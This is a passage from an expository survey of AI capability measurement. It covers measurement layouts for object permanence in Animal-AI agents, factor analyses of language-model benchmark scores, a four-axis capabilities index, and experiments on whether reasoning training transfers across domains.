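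The layout multiplies navigation by vision, so an agent needs both. Steering well doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. Inside the navigation bracket, the layout adds the terms, so one can compensate for another. For example, a tendency to veer right makes up for poor navigation when the reward is on the right.

The layout for O-PIAAGETS follows the same plan with seven abilities. It multiplies object permanence, vision and navigation, and navigation is itself a product of skill on flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava. It also multiplies object permanence by memory, because an agent that forgets where a reward went can't use the knowledge that the reward still exists.

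The third step uses Bayesian inference to work backwards from the agent's results to its abilities. It starts with almost any ability profile being possible. The layout gives the probability of the agent's exact pattern of passes and failures under each profile, and profiles that make this pattern likely gain weight. The result is an estimate of each ability with a margin of uncertainty.

A control task with no hidden object can still provide evidence about object permanence, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having object permanence and, independently, a 50% chance of being able to climb ramps. If it has both abilities, it finds a hidden reward at the top of a ramp 95% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. After one failure, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises from 50% to 66%, and so does the probability that it can't climb. The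 agent then passes a control task with the same ramp but the reward in view, which climbers pass 95% of the time and non-climbers 5%. This raises the probability that it lacks object permanence to 91%.

### How well the method recovered known abilities

Burden and colleagues first profiled 68 contestants from the Olympics, but the estimates were rough. Two agents, Juohmaru and AirbrainNM, each passed 54% of the tasks. Juohmaru's estimate was higher for navigation (2.50 against 1.50) and lower for vision (0.92 against 1.32), but the standard deviations were about 1.1 and 0.7 for navigation and 0.4 for vision, so the two may not differ at all. Burden and colleagues also couldn't check the profiles, because nobody knew the contestants' true abilities.

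The researchers split into two teams. Team A simulated the results of 30 artificial agents on the O-PIAAGETS tasks, and Team B wrote the layout and tried to recover the agents' abilities without knowing how Team A had designed them. Some agents passed a fixed share of tasks. Others had object permanence but one weakness, such as lava, and others coped with hidden rewards only in certain designs. Two "fraudsters" lacked object permanence and went to wherever they had last seen the reward.

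Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. On an ability scale from 0 to 1, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.15 for memory, 0.28 for object permanence and 0.38 for ramps. These errors are sizeable, since guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if true abilities were spread evenly along the scale. For the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in Team B's layout, the error for object permanence fell to 0.13, but the error for vision rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

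The researchers also held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results. They scored the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The baseline used the agent's overall pass rate as the prediction for every task. The layout averaged 0.127 across the 30 agents, and the baseline averaged 0.178. The layout did better for 21 agents, tied for four and did worse for five, including both fraudsters. Among the real contestants, it did better for those that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks.

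This is a weak baseline, since it ignores everything about the task. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, set a harder test using entries to the Melting Pot contest, in which artificial agents have to cooperate with others. They gave the same task labels to a measurement layout and to three ordinary prediction methods, from linear regression to more flexible machine learning. The layout's accuracy was competitive, but all four methods predicted poorly for several entries, perhaps because the labels missed whatever determined success. Unlike the other methods, the layout also helped explain the results by showing that the high-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required no cooperation. This suggests that the contest rewarded something other than what it was meant to test.

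In both studies, the held-out tasks came from the same pool as the other tasks, and the agents already existed. To forecast what a future agent will do, an evaluator would also have to forecast its abilities, and a layout provides no way to do that.

### Two agents with the same score

Two of Team A's agents passed the same share of tasks for quite different reasons.

| | Agent 6 | Agent 19 |
|---|---|---|
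| Team A's design | Passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with lava | Passes navigation and chick tasks, fails the rest |
| Overall pass rate | 53% | 53% |
| Estimated lava ability (0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Estimated ramp ability (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Suppose each agent faces a new task, with a large reward in plain view on flat ground and some lava to avoid. The overall pass rate gives a forecast of 53% for both. Leaving noise aside, the layout gives about 8% for Agent 6 and 98% for Agent 19, close to the 10% and 100% that Team A built in. A harder task, with the reward hidden at the top of a ramp and lava on the way, would be less informative because both agents would probably fail.

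The table is also wrong about Agent 19, which Team A did not design to have trouble with ramps. The agent fails cup and grid tasks, all of which include a ramp. Team B's layout had no variable for the type of task, so Team B attributed the failures to ramps, which fitted them best. Team B would therefore have predicted failure on an ordinary ramp with the reward in view, where the agent should pass according to Team A's design.

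### What happens when the layout is wrong

People have to write the layout by hand, which takes detailed knowledge. Burden and colleagues consider this, along with the need for a good battery, the method's biggest challenge. Flaws in the layout affected Team B's results for two other agents. Agent 8 nearly always failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green, but Team B had left colour out of its layout and reported a slight weakness with lava. Agent 17 had object permanence but a poor memory, and Team B rated it lower on both because the layout made object permanence depend on memory.

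Burden and colleagues suggest treating wide uncertainty as a sign that the layout lacks an important ability or bias, or that there are too few tasks. This will catch some errors but not the worst ones. The estimate of Agent 19's ramp ability was wrong, yet its standard deviation was only 0.01.

Team B also concluded that both fraudsters had object permanence, again with little uncertainty. Going to where the reward was last seen works on every task except some chick tasks in which the reward changes direction in the dark. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks with a hidden reward, so few tasks could distinguish object permanence from this strategy, and their results hardly affected the profile.

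### Controls and rival explanations

Real learning agents give less clear-cut results than simulated ones. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3, and tested them on 4,202 tasks using the same three designs. For comparison, they included random agents and a hand-coded agent that approaches any reward it can see but has no memory. Thirty children aged four to seven also played some of the tasks. The table gives some of the pass rates on the grid task.

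| Agent | Reward in view | Reward hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 3% |
| Hand-coded, no memory | 58% | 4% |
| Dreamer-v3, third training plan | 70% | 6% |
| PPO, fifth training plan | 5% | 3% |

The right-hand column alone does not distinguish the four agents. The middle column shows that the Dreamer agent could usually reach a reward in a hole, so its failure with hidden rewards is evidence that it lacks object permanence. The PPO agent could hardly do the task at all, so we can't infer anything about its object permanence from its 3% score. The children passed 74% of all the tasks they played, and the researchers found robust object permanence only in them.

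The study also shows why one kind of test is not enough. The hand-coded agent passed almost half of the chick tasks with hidden rewards, despite having no memory. An agent could pass many of these tasks just by going behind the largest wall, but that doesn't work on the cup task, where the walls are equally wide, or on the grid task, which has no walls. Going to where the reward was last seen works on the cup and grid tasks but not when the lights go out. If an agent passes all three kinds of task, its success is therefore much harder to explain without object permanence.

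In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) draw on animal research to warn that researchers can miss an ability when the test doesn't suit the subject. Dogs did badly on a test in which an experimenter carries a reward behind a screen in a container and leaves the reward there. Early studies concluded that dogs lack object permanence, but it later turned out that they were following the container. Similarly, language models have struggled to add large numbers partly because they process text in chunks that can contain several digits, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

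Researchers can also credit an agent with an ability it lacks. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Mitchell describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping.

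Mitchell thinks AI researchers largely neglect experiments of this kind, and her own group has tried to run one. They gave three AI models visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid, and asked the models to state the rule as well. When the models' grids were correct, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules relied on the numbers that represented colours in the text version of the puzzles, which people looking at the colours don't see. When given images, the models did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then got the size of the grid wrong. Accuracy scores can therefore overstate a model's reasoning on text puzzles and understate it on images.

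Some newer batteries include part of this protection. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) test video-generation models using 150 hand-designed scene generators. These randomly vary the lighting, camera angle and speed while keeping the structure of each task the same. A model therefore can't succeed by relying on one familiar camera angle, though it could still use a shortcut that works in every version.

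### Language models

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had three leading language models of the time control an Animal-AI agent. The models received an image of the arena and replied with commands such as "go forward 10" or "turn 90 degrees". They passed some of the simplest tasks and few of the harder ones, and children aged six to ten did better at every level.

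We can't tell from these results whether the models had object permanence. A model would often line up with the reward, narrowly miss it and have to turn back. It also received an image only after finishing each set of commands, so it could turn fully around and fail to see a reward at its side. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that performance may depend more on how hard the agent is to control than on the ability a task is meant to test.

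*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) is a more direct application. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues fitted a measurement layout to six language models from Google and OpenAI, using 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks, and had AI models rate what each question demands. They began with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the raters disagreed, and merged the rest into eight because questions that demanded one ability tended to demand others too.

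Their layout doesn't commit to either multiplying or averaging. For each ability that a question needs, it takes the margin *m*, meaning ability minus demand, and combines the *K* margins into one number:

*z* = *α* − (1/*τ*) log[(1/*K*) Σ exp(−*τm*)]

The chance of success is σ(*z*), and *α* is a constant shared by all the models. When *τ* is close to 0, the formula gives the average margin, so strong abilities can fully compensate for weak ones. As *τ* grows, the result approaches the lowest margin, so the weakest ability determines the result. For a question with four margins of 2 and one of −3, and with *α* = 0, averaging gives a 73% chance of success, using only the lowest margin gives 5%, and *τ* = 1, the value Prunty and colleagues chose, gives 20%.

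They chose it because it worked well on 20 simulated agents, where the correlation between true and recovered abilities averaged 0.84. But they generated the agents' results with the same equations they used to analyse them. This is a much easier test than the one Team B faced, and it doesn't show that real questions combine abilities as those equations do.

Of the eight abilities, the models did worst on object permanence, correctly answering 46% of the questions that required it, against 56 to 65% for the others. There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The raters used a separate scale for each ability, so scores for different abilities, such as object permanence and factual memory, are not strictly comparable. The estimate for object permanence was also the hardest to separate from the other seven. Finally, the questions were mostly text, so they tested whether a model can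 reason about unseen objects in a description, which may have little to do with tracking a ball behind a wall.

Prunty and colleagues also caution that the importance ratings they collected from 410 employees, like any human account of what a task requires, may not describe how an AI system does the task. People who write computer programs rely on planning and practised routines, while a language model may get the same result by matching patterns in its training data. A list of required abilities based on how people do the task could therefore include the wrong ones. They think the way to find out whether it does is to compare its predictions with how AI systems perform in use.

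## How many abilities explain language models' benchmark scores

A measurement layout requires evaluators to decide in advance which abilities matter, whereas factor analysis infers them from the scores. Factor analysis suits language models better than chimpanzees because thousands of models have been given the same tests under the same conditions. If a few factors accounted for all those scores, evaluators would have a good idea of which sub-skills to put in a battery. Maimon and colleagues stress that the analogy with human test-takers is mathematical rather than cognitive, so a factor need not correspond to anything in human psychology.

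Since 2023, researchers have variously reported that one, two, three or five factors explain language models' benchmark scores. They disagree partly because they chose different models and tests, and partly because they counted factors in different ways.

### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to count these abilities in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for about 82% of the variation in scores, which the researchers called comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The language-modelling factor mainly reflected scores on four tasks that test a model's grasp of raw text, such as predicting the next word of a tweet.

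The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. This is unsurprising with so few language models, because three factors and 27 tasks require 111 separate estimates by the formula Kearns gives. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found much the same three factors.

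Finding three factors does not rule out a general factor, because both can describe the same scores. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlated with language modelling at 0.22. A general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce all three correlations. This fit is not evidence that a general factor exists, because there are only three correlations to fit.

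*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut these to 591 because many were near-copies of each other. Samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

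Kearns reports that a model with those four abilities did not fit acceptably. A model with a general factor that influenced every test, plus a narrower factor that combined reading with subject knowledge, did fit. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation. People usually cite this study for finding a single factor, which leaves out the narrower one.

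### Later counts

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It used *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this test. It explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

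The same technique gave a less clear result in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). The first factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors passed the test. The researchers chose three, although two, or more than three, gave better predictions in some cases. Kearns's parallel analysis of 19 sub-tests indicated five factors.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports correlations instead of factors. The median rank correlation between pairs of its about 15 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. By the standard of construct validity, this small gap is only weak evidence that mathematics and coding are distinct abilities.

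The table includes one more study, by Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | Variation explained by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, structure specified in advance | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
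| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 1 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 5 | 72% of what all five explain |

The percentages in the last column are not strictly comparable. Krakauer's is higher partly because it comes from principal components, and Kearns's is a share of the variation that the factors explain, not of all the variation.

### What rises and falls in Krakauer's study

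Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as models have improved. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. The 90% in the table comes from the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks. To look for change, he analysed the models from each release period separately, using four benchmarks.

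| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The "fall" from 92% to 64% is a drop in how much the models of one period differ along a single dimension; the models themselves kept improving. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a single growing sample, the first component stayed above 90% and ended at 93%.

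Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which pulled ahead more on some tests than on others. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the four tests had nothing in common. The older benchmarks may also have become too easy. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the top, which alone would weaken the correlations.

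He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, from which he concludes that the general factor hides specialised abilities. But arithmetic alone would produce an average close to this. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Each model's remainders then sum to roughly zero, and five quantities that sum to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −0.25.

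Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

### Why the counts differ

According to the ADeLe Team, factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and AI rarely meets these conditions. The structure of human abilities changes little over the years, and psychologists spent decades making their tests cover it. The population of language models, however, changes with every release, and researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are popular.

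Newer and larger models do better at almost everything, so including them alongside older and smaller ones raises the correlations between tests. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, which will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can vary more from test to test.

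Two of the studies estimate how much of the general factor is explained by release date or model size. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. After he removed the trend over time, the largest component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. When Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, the average correlation between sub-tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component shrank by about a fifth.

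So date and size inflate the general factor but don't fully explain it. The rest could reflect a shared ability or the quality and quantity of training data, which date and size don't measure well.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor proves illusory when the analysis includes size. His figures don't quite support this. On the raw scores, the two largest factors accounted for 72% and 16% of the explained variation. When he converted the scores to a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near the floor and the ceiling, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, before he had added size to the model. Adding size barely changed these shares. The change of scale therefore explains why one factor no longer dominated, and the number of factors depends on the scoring rule, much as the sudden jumps in emergence do.

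Another problem with treating models as a population is that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. Many public models are also modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of 4,000 models may contain far fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence.

The choice of tests matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they included tasks that measure it, and a battery made only of exam questions could not have produced one. The ADeLe Team criticises an Epoch AI analysis on these grounds. Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks and found two components, general capability and one it nicknamed "Claudiness".

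Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, which is consistent with a single factor, but one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, that estimate is very uncertain. Still, a battery with several such puzzles might well have produced two factors, and the single factor found in 156 models may partly reflect how similar the ten benchmarks were.

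### Abilities that every model has, or none

An unstable population of models matters most for forecasting because factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. Suppose researchers give a battery of several reading tests and several planning tests to four models each year. For simplicity, each model gets one score on all the reading tests and one on all the planning tests.

| Model | Reading, every year | Planning, year 1 | Planning, year 2 | Planning, year 3 |
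|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| D | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

In year 1 every model has the same planning score, so planning cannot correlate with anything and the analysis yields one factor, reading. In year 2 only some models can plan, and planning is uncorrelated with reading, so a second factor appears. By year 3 every model plans perfectly, and the analysis yields one factor again, even though the models now have two abilities rather than the one they had in year 1.

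Real scores on an impossible test vary a little through luck. On 100 questions with four options each, models that guess at random score around 25, with a standard deviation of about 4. But luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another, so the analysis treats this variation as error.

An evaluator who wants to predict a capability that no model has is in the same position as someone testing in year 1. The evaluator can see that planning scores are low, but no sample of those scores, however large, can show whether planning will develop along with reading or separately, which is what the shared-component and branching views disagree about.

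Kearns's third factor is a case close to year 2. It covers tasks that require several steps of reasoning or keeping track of changes, such as following objects as people swap them, and it is mostly present in the largest models. If the sample had contained only small models, the analysis would probably have missed this factor, and nothing in the other factors would have shown that it would appear in larger models.

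The example also helps reconcile two claims that the ADeLe Team considers inconsistent: that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities, and that their abilities are "jagged", with surprising weaknesses next to great strengths. The claims are compatible if most models share the same weaknesses. A weakness that all models share lowers every model's score on some tests but doesn't add to the differences between models. The number of factors therefore counts the main ways in which a particular set of models differ, and these can be far fewer than the abilities the models have.

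### An index with four axes

Epoch AI combines its benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because models' scores on them are so closely correlated. But a single number can't correctly rank both people and models on every test. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

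A version with four axes appeared in September 2026. It treats groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Its developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from tests of chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks that a model has to work through by itself
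- legacy question answering, from older benchmarks that most models now find easy

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than the single-axis version, by about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on the developers' cross-validation measure. Some of that improvement probably comes from including human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from the models', so it doesn't show that four axes are needed to explain the models' scores alone.

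The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores for the average test-taker. When the developers fitted the index with no further assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of axes. The runs still disagreed when the developers required experts to be at least as good as less expert people on every axis. They agreed on the axes only after the developers added a second assumption, that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

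These assumptions are reasonable, but they improved the predictions by only about 107 points, so most of the advantage over a single axis comes from having more axes. The assumptions determine what those axes are, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as a list of sub-skills.

The fourth axis shows how the mix of models can create a factor. Nobody has run the benchmarks that define it most clearly on models released since mid-2024, so it may reflect the age of the tests as much as any ability.

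The index combines abilities in a compensatory way. A conjunctive version did not converge, and a compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. This is weak evidence against conjunctive combination, because the data may be too sparse to show which abilities a task requires. There are about six scores per test-taker, and they are whole-benchmark averages rather than answers to individual questions. So such an index can't yet give evaluators the kind of rule that would let them anticipate a steep rise.

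### Which statistical model predicts best

Prediction is a better test of these statistical models than fit, because a model with enough free parameters can fit almost anything. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 public language models and six benchmarks. It measured how well each structure matched the correlations between questions, then used the structure to predict answers that had been held back. In the table, *misfit* is the error in matching the correlations (lower is better). *Discrimination* is the chance that a structure gives a higher probability of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

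| Structure | Misfit | Discrimination | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General factor acting through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

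The structure in the last row matched the correlations best but was among the worst at prediction, which is a typical sign of overfitting. A general factor plus an unrelated factor for each benchmark did best overall. This resembles what Ilić and Gignac found, and it suggests that asking whether the scores reflect one ability or several is the wrong question.

The general factor added little, however. Six unrelated factors predicted the held-back answers almost as well as the best structure did, because those answers came from the same six benchmarks, and a model's other answers on a benchmark predict the rest well. A general factor should matter more for a benchmark the model has never taken, but this comparison did not test that. Hardy and colleagues also found that flexible structures still fitted well after they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a good fit does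 not prove that the factors match the abilities the benchmarks are named for.

Kearns's experiment comes closer to what a forecaster needs. He left out each of the 19 sub-tests in turn and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing sub-test to work out how it depends on those abilities, and predicted the highest 20%. He compared predictions based on model size alone, on five principal components (the approach Ruan and colleagues use in their forecasts), and on his own model, which lets size influence the abilities and allows for error in each test. The table gives the average squared error on his transformed scale, and its second column excludes the sub-test on the timing of events.

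| Prediction from | All 19 sub-tests | Without the timing sub-test |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Kearns's model | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Both methods that use other test scores predict results more accurately than model size does on all 19 sub-tests. This is good evidence for the battery idea, and it shows that benchmark scores contain information beyond model size.

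It is unclear which of those two methods is more accurate. Kearns's model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sub-tests, which would happen by chance nearly one time in five. About 70% of its advantage in average error comes from the timing sub-test, and Kearns calculated that the overall difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). Kearns's model is promising, but an evaluator would lose little by using principal components instead.

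The errors on particular sub-tests matter more for predicting emergence. All three methods did worst on the timing sub-test, where Kearns's model had an error of 5.88, five times its average. That sub-test belongs to his third factor, which is found mostly in the largest models. When few of the weaker models can do a task, their scores contain little information about how it depends on other abilities. Another sub-test from the same factor, on tracking shuffled objects, had an error close to the average, so late-developing abilities are not always this hard to predict. But the method needs some above-chance scores on the missing test, and there are no such scores for a capability that no model has yet.

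## Whether improving one ability improves the others

Benchmark scores tend to rise together across models, but that doesn't show what happens to the other abilities when a developer improves one. If the others improve too, evaluators can use a battery to track progress towards capabilities it doesn't test. Otherwise, this works only as long as developers keep improving everything at once.

Greg Burnham raised this problem in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, after Google launched Gemini 3 with leading scores on 19 varied benchmarks. In a principal component analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark scores, the first component explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive, and the main ones were between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a simple average of the benchmarks.

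The second component was much weaker, and a parallel analysis found it only borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's nickname, "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models.

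### Two worlds with the same correlations

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so raises every score. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and developers must do separate work to improve each one. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work at once, and every score goes up.

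Suppose three developers have a small, a medium and a large budget, and their models score 30, 50 and 70 respectively on each of three tests: coding, mathematics and planning. The budgets may have bought different amounts of a single ability that all three tests measure, or each developer may have split its budget evenly between three separate abilities. In both cases, the tests correlate perfectly and the analysis returns one component.

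The medium developer then spends a year on new training, enough to add 30 points to whatever it improves. An evaluator forecasts the developer's planning score from the average of its coding and mathematics scores.

| World and training | Battery average, used as the forecast | Actual planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, any training | 80 | 80 |
| Contingent, coding only | 65 | 50 |
| Contingent, planning only | 50 | 80 |

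In the second row the evaluator raises a false alarm, and in the third it misses the new capability. If the developer had kept splitting its budget evenly, the forecast would have been right in both worlds. So a forecasting method that was accurate in the past may fail once training priorities change.

Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models, without separate investment in advanced mathematics, did not become exceptional at it. The evidence is weak, partly because the component is barely significant. Principal component analysis also makes each new component independent of the earlier ones. Since the first has only positive weights, the second must mix positive and negative ones, so some tests would have negative weights even if agentic training did no harm to mathematics. Burnham also filled in missing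 scores from the five most similar models, which for a Claude model probably include other Claude models. This could make Claude models look more alike than they are. Finally, the results would look much the same if one ability explained most of the differences between models and each company added a speciality.

Burnham considers developers' spending on industry-specific training data stronger evidence. But developers might spend this money even if the training improved models far beyond those industries. An experiment that improves one ability and then measures the others can help resolve this question, which more correlations won't settle.

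### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 public models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment. They further trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems using different methods.

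One method was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In this case, they were correct solutions generated by a larger model. The other was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to repeat what led to right answers. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
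|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

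The two trained copies are within four points of each other on both mathematics tests, but 19 points apart on programming and 28 on following instructions. That couldn't happen in a strict deep world. Some of the difference is probably due to format, though. A score of 2.3 on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no judgements, is far below guessing, so the model probably wasn't answering in the required form.

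The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, and Huan and colleagues conclude that this method generalises well. They measure transfer as the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the relative gain in mathematics, times 100. For the other reasoning tests, this was about 80, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start.

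That low starting score looks unreliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from the same collection. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 54.3 on ACPBench in their tests, not 10.7. The original gain of 55 points is therefore probably due more to how the first group ran the test than to better planning. The next table compares the changes in score, in percentage points.

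| Test | Qwen, first study | Qwen, second study | Gemma, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| GPQA | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

For Qwen, the transfer to science, programming and planning persisted on a smaller scale, but the small gains in following instructions and spotting falsehoods became losses. Gemma mostly got slightly worse outside mathematics. This is weaker evidence against the deep explanation because Gemma hardly improved at mathematics either, so there was little improvement to transfer.

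One result from the second study suggests that abilities are shared. Qwen scored 46.2 on AIME 2024 after training on 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 programming problems, compared with 33.1 after training on the mathematics problems alone. This was only one training run, but scores on the other mathematics tests also rose.

### Training on six kinds of reasoning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied a wider range of domains. There were six: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which means predicting a program's output or inferring its input. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 examples from a single domain, and tested each model on all six.

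Mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other domains. Logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly, although the larger model's table scores also rose modestly with training on other domains. The researchers kept the saved version with the best average score across all the tests, which favours broad improvement and makes the lack of transfer to logic more notable.

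The benefit also depended on how hard the test was. Training in other areas helped with the easier mathematics and programming tests, much less with AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all with the tests on which the untrained models did worst. This makes forecasting harder, because the capabilities evaluators want to predict are usually the ones current models do worst on.

Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, their 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.9 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam but lost 9.2 on HumanEval, a test of basic programming.

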